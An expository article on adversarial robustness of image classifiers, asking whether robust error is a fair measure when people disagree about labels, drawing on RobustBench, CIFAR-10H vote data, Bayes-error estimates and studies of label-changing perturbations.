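# Is robust error the right measure of robustness when people disagree about the correct label?

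## What robust error is and how it is measured

Robust error measures how often a small, deliberate change to an input can make a classifier's answer wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Researchers compute robust error mostly for images.

An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture and returns one class, such as "cat" or "truck". Its builders evaluate it on a test set, which consists of pictures they kept out of its training. Each picture has one recorded label, which counts as correct. The classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures for which it returns the recorded label.

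High accuracy on ordinary pictures does not protect a classifier against tampering. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a small photograph of a cat. An attacker who can work out how the classifier's output depends on each pixel can make some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker so that the classifier returns "dog", though most viewers would still see the same cat. A picture altered in this way to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example, and such pictures are easy to make against an undefended classifier. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against these attacks, includes one ordinary network that labels 94.78% of its test pictures correctly. When an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range, the network's accuracy drops to 0.0%.

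### The formula, part by part

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its recorded label and $B(x)$ for the set of changed versions of $x$ that an attacker may use. Then

$$\text{robust error}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\Big].$$

Robust error is the average score over many randomly drawn inputs, each with a recorded label. An input scores 1 if the classifier gives any allowed changed version $x'$ a label different from the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

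The average, written $\mathbb{E}$, is over all inputs that the classifier might be given. Researchers can't test all of them, so they average over a test set. A robust error of 30% on 10,000 test pictures means that 3,000 of them have at least one allowed version that the classifier gets wrong.

The formula compares the classifier's answer on the altered picture with $y$, the single class that somebody assigned to the original. Some related definitions don't use a label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a classifier as locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same everywhere within a given distance, whether or not that answer is right. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is locally robust at every input, but its robust error is 90% if there are ten equally common classes. Robust error therefore counts ordinary mistakes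 as well as instability, and it is never lower than ordinary error because the unaltered picture is one of the allowed versions.

Researchers usually define the perturbation set $B(x)$ by a distance, most often the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference between two pictures at any single colour value. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker may change every value in the picture, as long as no value changes by more than the limit.

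The maximum makes robust error a worst-case measure. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its maximum over the perturbation set is 1 if the classifier gets even one allowed version wrong. A picture with one misclassified version among billions counts as much as one that is misclassified under nearly every allowed change.

Robust error takes the worst case over changes to each input, but it averages over the inputs themselves, and it has to. Izza and Marques-Silva also describe global robustness, which requires the classifier's answer to stay constant around every possible input. When inputs vary continuously, no classifier with two or more answers can meet this requirement, because there must be a boundary between the answers, and two points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Robust error allows such a boundary.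 A correctly placed one raises a classifier's robust error only by the share of inputs that lie within the attacker's reach of it.

### The standard test on small pictures

Most published scores come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. It has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. In the usual test, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, a limit researchers write as 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues use this limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

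Small changes to each colour value allow a very large number of possible pictures. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and the perturbation set has $17^{3072}$ members, a number nearly 3,800 digits long. Nobody can check them all, so every reported score is an estimate of the maximum over the set, from either below or above.

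### Attacks overstate robust accuracy and proofs understate it

One way to estimate the maximum is to attack the classifier by searching for allowed changes that make it fail. The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed change and computes, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier's output worse. It then moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats. Finding a wrong answer proves that the classifier is not robust on that picture, but finding none proves very little, because the search may have missed a change that causes one.

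The other way is to prove that no failing version exists. A verifier, a program for checking networks, computes a lower bound on the margin between the recorded class's score and its nearest rival's that holds for every picture in the perturbation set. If the bound is above zero, the classifier's answer cannot change within that set. Finding the exact smallest margin is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so no known method does it quickly for every network. Faster methods use looser bounds. Interval bound propagation, for instance, passes the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel through the network layer by layer. The resulting ranges contain every output an attacker could cause, along with many that no attacker could, so a verifier can fail to certify a picture that is safe.

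Ten pictures are enough to see how the two estimates bracket the truth.

| Pictures | Does a failing version exist? | Attack | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No | Finds nothing | Succeeds |
| 5 | No | Finds nothing | Runs out of time |
| 6 | Yes | Finds nothing | Cannot succeed |
| 7 to 9 | Yes | Finds one | Cannot succeed |
| 10 | Yes, the original itself | Error before any change | Cannot succeed |

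True robust accuracy is 5 out of 10. The model still classifies six pictures correctly under the attack, which gives an estimate of 60%. The proof covers four, which gives 40%. A better attack might also succeed on picture 6, and a faster verifier might finish the proof for picture 5, but no valid attack can lower the first estimate below 50%, and no valid proof can raise the second above 50%. The lower figure is called certified accuracy. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) calls it "verified robust accuracy" and defines it as the share of test points that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps stable.

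For real networks, the range between the two bounds can be very narrow or so wide that it is almost useless. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and its robust accuracy was 41.99% under a strong attack. The verifier could not finish a proof for any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds, so they put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. They then trained a second network of the same design, this time also aiming to make its robustness easier to prove. It scored 36.69% under attack and 35.84% by proof, so its true robust accuracy on the pictures tested is known to within one percentage point. However, its ordinary accuracy was 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first network.

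Because proofs are so costly, headline scores nearly always come from attacks, and weak attacks flatter. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the user guide to the leaderboard's software, give a small demonstration with 50 test pictures. One defended network appears to have 58% robust accuracy under a basic attack. Two stronger attacks bring it down to 52% on the same pictures. (Across the whole test set the network scores 59.53% under the full set of attacks, a reminder that the bracket holds only for the pictures tested.)

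Much larger errors occur when a defence happens to disrupt the attack's search. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that adds random noise to its input and combines the results from several resolutions. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under a standard set of attacks, but 11% under an attack they designed specifically for this defence. Their first attempt had underestimated robust accuracy because a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit, and an attack gives a valid bound on robust accuracy only if its changes stay inside the perturbation set.

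### Where the measure came from

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces two definitions that came before this formula. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues measured robustness at an input by the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. In 2018, Madry and colleagues set a limit on the size of the change and measured the largest loss an attacker could cause within that limit. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the recorded label.

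The two are closely related. If a classifier labels a picture correctly, the picture counts as an error at limit $\varepsilon$ exactly when its smallest answer-flipping change is no larger than $\varepsilon$. What separated them was practical use. Computing a smallest change for every picture is expensive, and Pang and colleagues give this as the reason why the older definition never caught on as a goal for training. The 2018 version fits into ordinary training with one alteration:

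$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $L$ for the loss. The loss replaces the count of errors because the count does not change when the parameters change very slightly, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network and then adjusts it to do better on the attacked pictures. This is called adversarial training, and most of the leading scores come from networks trained this way.

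Researchers could therefore both train on robust error and report it. Robust error is also precise, because it has one correct value for a given test set, perturbation set and classifier. Two laboratories that disagree about the value can settle the matter with a better attack. Croce and colleagues started RobustBench to use this precision, at a time when the subject had more than 3,000 papers and it was often unclear which defences worked. They mainly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but also accept evaluations by stronger attacks built for a particular model.

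### Current scores

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The ImageNet rows below come from the RobustBench user guide as of May 2026. ImageNet has larger images than CIFAR-10 and 1,000 classes, and its perturbation limit is 4/255.

| Classifier | Test | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack |
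|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Undefended network | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Best model in the user guide | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which is higher than any result on the guide's list. It used AutoAttack at the same limit and followed RobustBench's procedure on 5,000 pictures. The network had a billion parameters and was trained on about a billion pictures.

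*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 76.63%, but it is harder to compare because the model makes random choices as it runs. RobustBench excludes such models because randomness often hampers the attack without removing the weakness. The evaluation used a version of AutoAttack made for random models, averaging over 20 random runs at each step. However, Zhang and colleagues found that, for a different random defence, more runs kept helping the attack until they reached about 100.

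All of these figures are upper estimates. The second entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would be first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a more suitable attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Proven accuracies are much lower. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, for a specialised network.

### What the measure assumes about people

A leaderboard score counts every failure as the classifier's fault. This is fair if the recorded label is the only correct one for each input and no change in the perturbation set alters the correct label. A perfect classifier would then have a robust error of zero, and any error above zero would come from mistakes that someone could in principle fix.

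Both conditions concern how people would label the pictures. People may already disagree about a blurred photograph before it is attacked, and an allowed change can make a picture look more like a different class. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, from a small study with human viewers, that about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their recorded labels. A classifier that followed human judgement on every such picture would still have errors counted against it, and training it to remove those errors would teach it to contradict the people whose judgement the labels are supposed to record. Whether a lower robust error still means a better classifier therefore depends on how often the two conditions fail and on what the classifier should do when they fail.

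## The label when people disagree about the input

The recorded label $y$ in the formula for robust error is somebody's decision. For CIFAR-10, the dataset's makers searched the internet for class names such as "cat", shrank the pictures they found to 32 by 32 pixels, and then asked people to filter out the mislabelled ones. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that the labels were in effect assigned before the pictures were shrunk. Nobody had to choose among the ten classes by looking at a small picture.

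When people do have to choose, they sometimes disagree. What a correct answer would be then depends on why they disagree.

### Why people disagree

Sometimes a picture has lost the information needed to determine the correct label. For example, a blurred photograph of an animal's back could show a cat or a dog. The owner would know which it is, but someone who sees only the picture can justify no more than a probability, such as 60% cat. Even if thirty out of fifty viewers vote for "cat", the animal may be a dog.

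In other cases the picture is sharp but the category is vague. Suppose the classes are "tadpole" and "frog", and the photograph shows an animal with four legs and half a tail. A viewer could know everything about this animal and still not know what to call it. Many everyday categories are vague in this way. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, trace the idea to Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, which showed that members of natural categories share a family resemblance rather than defining features.

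Philosophers disagree about what is true at such a border. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that the tadpole becomes a frog at an exact moment that nobody can know. Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine count "this is a frog" as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, so in the border region it is neither true nor false. Degree theorists allow the sentence to be partly true. None of these views gives someone building a test set a good reason to mark "tadpole" as a mistake because the recorded label is "frog". On Williamson's view the recorded label could be right, but only by luck, and on the other two views neither label is simply correct.

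People may also apply different criteria. One viewer calls any vehicle with an open load bed a truck, while another uses the word only for lorries and calls a pickup an automobile. Both can see the pickup clearly and apply their own rule correctly. The correct label depends on which rule the classifier is supposed to follow. The dataset's makers can choose that rule and write it down, but until they do, the label just reflects how whoever supplied it uses the word.

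A sharper photograph would settle the disagreement about the animal's back, and a written definition would settle the one about the pickup. Neither would settle the one about the tadpole, unless the definition added a boundary that the ordinary word doesn't have. We can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone, because any of them could produce a 60–40 split.

Researchers who work with language data have studied this problem for longer than those who attack image classifiers. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when annotators (the people who supply labels) give their best judgement, which excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank credits Aroyo and Welty (2015) with the idea that an item can have a range of reasonable interpretations, and reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found plausible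 variation in at least 20% of their data. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and still disagreed when they had more context, so lost information can't fully explain their disagreement.

Separating errors from real variation is still hard, as Plank admits. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement and statistically split the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's bias, passing noise and what they call relational alignment. Their framework includes a check on whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each person better describes a task.

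### Fifty opinions on every test picture

CIFAR-10 is unusual in having votes from many people on every test picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recruited 2,571 people online and showed each of them 200 of the 10,000 test pictures, enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels. Participants clicked one of ten class names arranged around the picture, as quickly and accurately as they could but with no time limit. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials to check their attention, and Peterson and colleagues dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. The remaining 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per picture, make up the CIFAR-10H dataset.

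How much disagreement it contains depends heavily on where one draws the line. On 64.4% of the pictures, at least one person dissented, according to Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*. Serious dissent is much rarer. One measure is the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everybody agrees and grows as the votes spread over more classes. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) counted 886 pictures, about 9%, with an entropy of at least 0.25. (It also cites an earlier figure of around 30% with high disagreement, apparently based on a lower cut-off.)

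*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) turned the ten-way choice into yes/no questions such as "cat or not?" and found that labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the pictures. This is consistent with the 64.4%, because someone who mistakes a cat for a dog still agrees with the other labelers that it isn't a truck. For its harder test, the paper kept only the 441 pictures with at most 90% agreement.

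The 64.4% figure is a poor guide to how many pictures are ambiguous. Suppose every picture were perfectly clear and each viewer misclicked or misread 2% of the time. The chance that 51 viewers all agreed would then be $0.98^{51}$, or about 36%, which is almost exactly the share of unanimous pictures in CIFAR-10H. But slips can't explain all the disagreement, because at that rate only about five pictures in 10,000 would fall to 90% agreement or lower, far fewer than the 441 that did. The data look like a small set of contested pictures plus occasional stray votes on the rest.

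Lost information probably explains much of that core. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, and Battleday and colleagues compare the effect to removing information. People most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. A vague border or different criteria could partly explain the confusion between automobiles and trucks, but could hardly explain the other two.

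### Classifiers are often sure where people are divided

In September 2026, Singh and Pakrashi tested whether ambiguous pictures can be found without asking people, by looking for those that classifiers label with low confidence. They used eight networks from three families and two datasets, CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ consists of small grey photographs of faces, each labelled by up to ten people with one of eight expressions, such as fear or contempt.

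They call a picture unanimous for people if every vote names the same class, and unanimous for the models if all eight networks return the same class. They count people and models as aligned on a picture if both groups are unanimous or both are divided.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
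| People unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |

Singh and Pakrashi worry most about the third row, where the models' agreement hides a divided human vote. For CIFAR-10H the worry seems overstated. A single dissenter among about 51 people puts a picture in that row, and the models' majority answer was wrong on only 8 of the row's 5,044 pictures. The average entropy of the human votes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.075, about what two dissenters out of 51 would produce by choosing the same class.

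FER+, by contrast, had an average entropy of 0.247, close to that of an 8–2 split. If ten voters each slipped 2% of the time, about 18% of faces would have at least one dissenting vote, but 72% had one. The models' majority answer was also wrong on 103 of the 1,195 faces in the third row.

The rank correlation between each model's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes is better evidence, because it takes into account how much people disagreed and needs no cut-off. It was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Stray votes probably lower the CIFAR-10H correlations by scrambling the ranking of pictures that almost everyone labels the same way. Even so, a classifier's confidence is too weakly related to human disagreement to determine which pictures to exempt from a robustness test, so somebody has to collect the votes.

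### The line example and its 5% floor

Disagreement limits how well any classifier can score, even without an attacker. An artificial example shows how to calculate this limit. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. Nobody calls an input below 4 a cat, everybody calls an input above 6 a cat, and the share who say "cat" rises evenly from 0 to 1 between 4 and 6, so it is a quarter at 4.5 and a half at 5. The recorded label for each test input is the answer of one person picked at random.

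The lowest error that any classifier can reach in such a situation is the Bayes error. Write $p(x)$ for the share of people who say "cat" at input $x$. A classifier that answers "cat" there disagrees with the recorded label with probability $1-p(x)$, and one that answers "not cat" disagrees with probability $p(x)$. The best it can do is to pick the smaller of the two everywhere, so with two classes

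$$\text{Bayes error}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}\big].$$

On the line, the best classifier says "cat" above 5. It makes no errors below 4 or above 6. Between 4 and 5 it disagrees with the minority who say "cat", and between 5 and 6 with the minority who don't:

$$\frac{1}{10}\left[\int_4^5\frac{x-4}{2}\,dx+\int_5^6\frac{6-x}{2}\,dx\right]=\frac{1}{10}\left[\frac14+\frac14\right]=5\%.$$

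A fifth of the inputs are contested, and the best classifier is wrong on a quarter of those, so its error is 5%. A flawed classifier that labels inputs "cat" only above 7 has an error of 20%. Better training could remove only 15 points of that.

The meaning of the 5% depends on why people disagree. If the inputs have lost information, and the votes are as good a guide to the animals as the inputs allow, the best classifier is wrong about 5% of the animals. If "cat" is vague between 4 and 6, the 5% is only how often the classifier disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and it has made no identifiable mistake.

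Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error of real datasets by averaging the minority share over all items. The method needs only the votes, not a classifier or even the pictures. For photographs of clothing divided into two groups, they estimated 3.5%. For decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they used the reviewers' scores, and their estimates ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022.

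Ishida and colleagues regrouped CIFAR-10's ten classes into two in four different ways, for instance animals against artefacts. Each time, one network's error on the recorded labels was below the Bayes error their method had estimated from CIFAR-10H, which should be impossible. They suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, but its error on a fresh set of pictures was also below the estimate. A shortage of votes can't be the cause either, since Ushio and colleagues prove that it makes the estimate too low on average.

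Ishida and colleagues attribute the network's error below the estimated floor to the labels. The recorded labels in effect come from the full-size pictures, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken ones. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error rose to the estimated floor or slightly above it.

This counts against treating human disagreement as the limit of what a classifier can know. CIFAR-10H measures what people can make out in a picture, but the pixels may contain more information, and the network had presumably learned to use details in the small pictures that people miss. Where that happens, the recorded label is a fair standard for the network even though people disagree.

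### What a majority vote hides

Dataset makers who do collect several opinions usually keep only the most popular one. In the line example, this would label every input above 5 "cat" and every input below it "not cat". The best classifier's error would fall from 5% to zero, even though people would disagree about the inputs as much as before. An input at 5.1, where 55% of people say "cat", would have the same label as an input at 9, where everybody does. A classifier that answers "not cat" at 5.1 agrees with 45% of people, but its answer would count as an error.

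Once votes are reduced to majority labels, nobody can recover the lost detail from those labels. *How many labelers do you have?* proves this for a family of simple two-class models. A small panel of reliable people and a large panel of unreliable ones can produce the same pattern of majority labels. Larger panels make the problem worse, because the majority becomes more consistent and a classifier trained on the majority labels becomes more overconfident. In a test on 108 photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two similar birds, training on the individual votes of panels of up to 35 people gave lower error and more accurate probabilities than training on majority labels.

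Majority voting does have advantages. The same analysis shows that it is less affected by errors in the statistical model of the voters. It is also the right target for someone who needs a single answer that agrees with as many people as possible. But later users should be able to undo it, and often they can't. ImageNet's creators, for example, no longer have the individual votes behind its labels.

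### Scores that use the votes

Peterson and colleagues propose to score a classifier against the whole label distribution. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class before they return an answer, and the score compares these probabilities with the shares of human votes:

$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{people}}(c\mid x)\,\log p_{\text{classifier}}(c\mid x).$$

This is called cross-entropy, and lower is better. If 60% of people say "cat", the classifier scores best by giving "cat" a probability of 60%, and does worse if it is certain of either answer.

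Such soft scoring reveals differences between models that scoring against single labels does not. Peterson and colleagues further trained a standard network, VGG, on either single labels or vote shares. The two versions had almost equal cross-entropies against the recorded labels, at 0.20 and 0.21. Against the human votes, the version trained on single labels had a cross-entropy of 0.54, and the version trained on vote shares had 0.34.

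Soft scoring requires probabilities, however, and robust error looks only at the final answer. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep the final answer and change how much each error counts. For a yes/no question, they give item $i$ the value

$$\Delta_i=\log\frac{n_{i,\text{yes}}+1}{n_{i,\text{no}}+1},$$

where the $n$'s are the numbers of votes. The sign of $\Delta_i$ gives the majority answer and its size gives the cost of getting the item wrong. An error on an item with a 10–0 vote costs 2.40 and an error on a 6–4 item costs 0.34, about a seventh as much. The final score, normalized excess cost, is the total cost of the classifier's errors divided by the cost of getting everything wrong.

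A classifier of online comments had an ordinary error of 5.3% and a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, so most of its errors were on comments that annotators had disagreed about. For photographs of turkeys, which annotators had checked for injuries, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. The method also suits categories whose boundary someone has chosen. In Kang and Mussmann's health data, a systolic blood pressure of 130 separates the two classes, and they weight each error by the patient's distance from 130. The weighting lowered the score from 21.7% to 14.8%.

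Kang and Mussmann also test a simpler weight, the vote margin, which is 1 for a unanimous item and 0 for an even split. The margin exactly equals the error that a wrong choice adds to the unavoidable Bayes error. If 70% of people say "cat", the wrong choice has an error rate of 70%, while the right one has 30%. The difference is 40 percentage points, the same as the vote margin. Weighting by the margin therefore subtracts the Bayes error and rescales the remaining error.

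| Scored against | Says "cat" above 5 | Says "cat" above 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | 5% | 20% |
| The majority | 0% | 20% |
| The majority, weighted by vote margin | 0% | 16.7% |

Changing the score may matter less in practice than you would expect from these numbers. In Kang and Mussmann's experiments, methods ranked almost the same by normalized excess cost as by ordinary error, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98, so a leaderboard would show lower errors in nearly the same order. Training on the costs also brought no consistent improvement. Kang and Mussmann warn that unanimous annotators may share a bias, and that assigning a low cost to errors on contested items can excuse poor performance on groups whose views few annotators share.

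Which score makes sense depends on why people disagree. Soft scoring suits inputs that have lost information, because the best available answer is a probability. Cost weighting suits vague borders, because an error carries no penalty when people are evenly split. Neither helps much with the pickup, where averaging two rules produces a standard that nobody holds. It would be better there to pick one rule, or to score the classifier separately against each group's labels.

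### Most benchmark pictures are clear

A defender of robust error can reply that disagreement hardly matters for the pictures researchers use to compute it. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which presents a method for combining several people's labels, describes agreement on CIFAR-10H as unrealistically high for a typical labelling project and uses a harder subset as its main test. Battleday and colleagues also found strong consensus on most pictures. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) agrees, but says there are still enough uncertain pictures to study.

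The numbers mostly support the defender. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fails on about 26% of test pictures under attack. Counting the network as correct on the 886 most contested pictures would lower that figure by at most 9 points, so disagreement about the original pictures can't explain most of the robust error on CIFAR-10. The defender's reply would fail on a dataset like FER+, where people disagree about nearly three-quarters of the test set.

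It also covers only the original pictures. Robust error depends on every altered version too, and people can disagree about the label of an altered version even when they agree about the original. In the line example, nobody calls an input at 3.5 a cat, but an attacker who can move it by 1 can take it to 4.5, where a quarter of people call it a cat.

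## The perturbation set and changes that alter what people see

When an attacker moves an input from 3.5 to 4.5, most people still say "not cat". But suppose the input starts at 4.6, where 30% of people say "cat", and the recorded label is the majority's answer, "not cat". An attacker who adds 1 moves it to 5.6, where 80% of people say "cat". The best classifier, which says "cat" above 5, agrees with most people there, but robust error counts its answer as a failure because the recorded label is "not cat". The flawed classifier says "cat" only above 7, so it passes even though most people disagree with it at 5.6.

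The same limit of 1 is too small elsewhere on the line. An input at 1 could move up by 3 and nobody would still call it a cat. A good classifier should give the same answer over that whole range, but the test covers only a third of it. No single limit suits every input even in this example, where position on the line completely determines how people answer, and distance is a much poorer guide to how people label pictures.

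### Over-sensitive and over-invariant errors

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made two altered copies of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. In one they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and in the other they added random noise too faint for a viewer to notice. The $\ell_2$ size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, and it is 19 for both copies. If the limit on the size of a change is 19 or more, the perturbation set includes the pineapple image, and robust error penalises a classifier for no longer labelling it a goldfinch. A lower limit excludes the pineapple image, but it also excludes the harmless noise.

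A classifier can therefore go wrong in two opposite ways. Write $O(x)$ for the label that people give $x$, and let $O(x)=\bot$ if they can't give it any label. Start from an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, and let $x'$ be a changed version within the limit. The classifier makes an over-sensitive error if its answer changes although people's label does not:

$$f(x')\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad O(x')=O(x).$$

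It makes an over-invariant error if its answer stays the same although people now see a different class:

$$f(x')=f(x),\quad O(x')\neq O(x)\quad\text{and}\quad O(x')\neq\bot.$$

Robust error looks only at whether the classifier's answer still equals the recorded label, so it gets two of the four possible cases wrong.

| | People keep their label | People change their label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier keeps its answer | Correct, and passes | Over-invariant error, but passes |
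| Classifier changes its answer | Over-sensitive error, and fails | Correct if it matches the new label, but fails |

Adjusting the limit can't remove both kinds of error. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a new label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

If the limit is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the perturbation set contains a picture that people label differently, and a classifier with no failures at $x$ must get that picture wrong. If the limit is at or below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that people would ignore, such as the noise on the goldfinch. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always matches people's judgments is as hard as the classification task.

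### Handwritten digits with new labels

To measure how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It was the only dataset on which networks could resist large changes. Its pixel values run from 0 to 1, and they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4.

The researchers searched automatically for label-changing perturbations. For each test digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted pictures of other digits, found the one closest to the test digit, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label.

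| Limit per pixel | How the change was made | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The unaltered digits were not ambiguous. All viewers gave the same label to 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The last row implies an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier that follows human judgement. For 88% of those test digits, an allowed change led most viewers to choose a different label. A classifier that changed its answer with the viewers would fail the robustness test on all of these digits, so its robust accuracy on the sample could be at most 12%.

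A network published in 2019 nevertheless had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at the 0.4 limit. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the viewers' labels on only 63% (the introduction to the same paper gives 60%). It matched them on 12% of the hand-made digits. Viewers relabelled 37% of the first group and 88% of the second, so these are the figures one would expect if the network had ignored every successful change. The proof is correct, but on many of these altered digits the network should have given a different label from the recorded one.

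Other defended networks did badly too. On digits that viewers had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, a defended network with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that limit gave the new label 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network.

A limit of 0.4 is huge, because it lets an attacker change every pixel by 40% of its range, and a smaller limit would certainly admit fewer label-changing perturbations. But training against small changes also affects how a network responds to large ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with a series of limits and found that those trained with higher limits agreed less often with viewers on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on these digits, although the changes were far larger than any used in their training.

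### Why a test set can reward the wrong feature

A simplified version of a model from the same paper shows how a network can ignore the shape of a digit and still do well on a test set. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, and its sign is the correct label. The second is $+1$ or $-1$. In the test data it has the same sign as the first number 95% of the time, but only because whoever collected the data left out unusual cases. An attacker may change each number by up to 0.99.

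A classifier that uses only the second number has a robust accuracy of 95%, because the attacker can't change that number's sign. A classifier that uses only the first number is right about every unaltered input, but its robust accuracy is zero, because a change of slightly more than $\tfrac12$ reverses that number's sign. That change also reverses the correct label, so the classifier is still right after the attack. Robust error therefore ranks a classifier that relies on a coincidental correlation in the dataset above one that has learned the task.

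MNIST contains features like the second number. For instance, the count of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit in the dataset is an 8, and it remains predictive under changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues made such shortcuts harder to use by also rotating and shifting the digits during training. The resulting networks agreed with viewers more often, but those trained with large limits still agreed less often than an undefended network.

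### How far a CIFAR-10 photograph can change

The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is only about 3% of each colour value's range, so the results for digits don't directly apply. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide the perturbation set into changes that keep the human label and changes that flip it. They treat all changes at 8/255 as keeping the label. At 16/255 they find a mixture, and at 32/255 many changes flip it. Their example pictures include a frog that looks partly like a deer at 16/255, which adversarial training requires the network to keep calling a frog.

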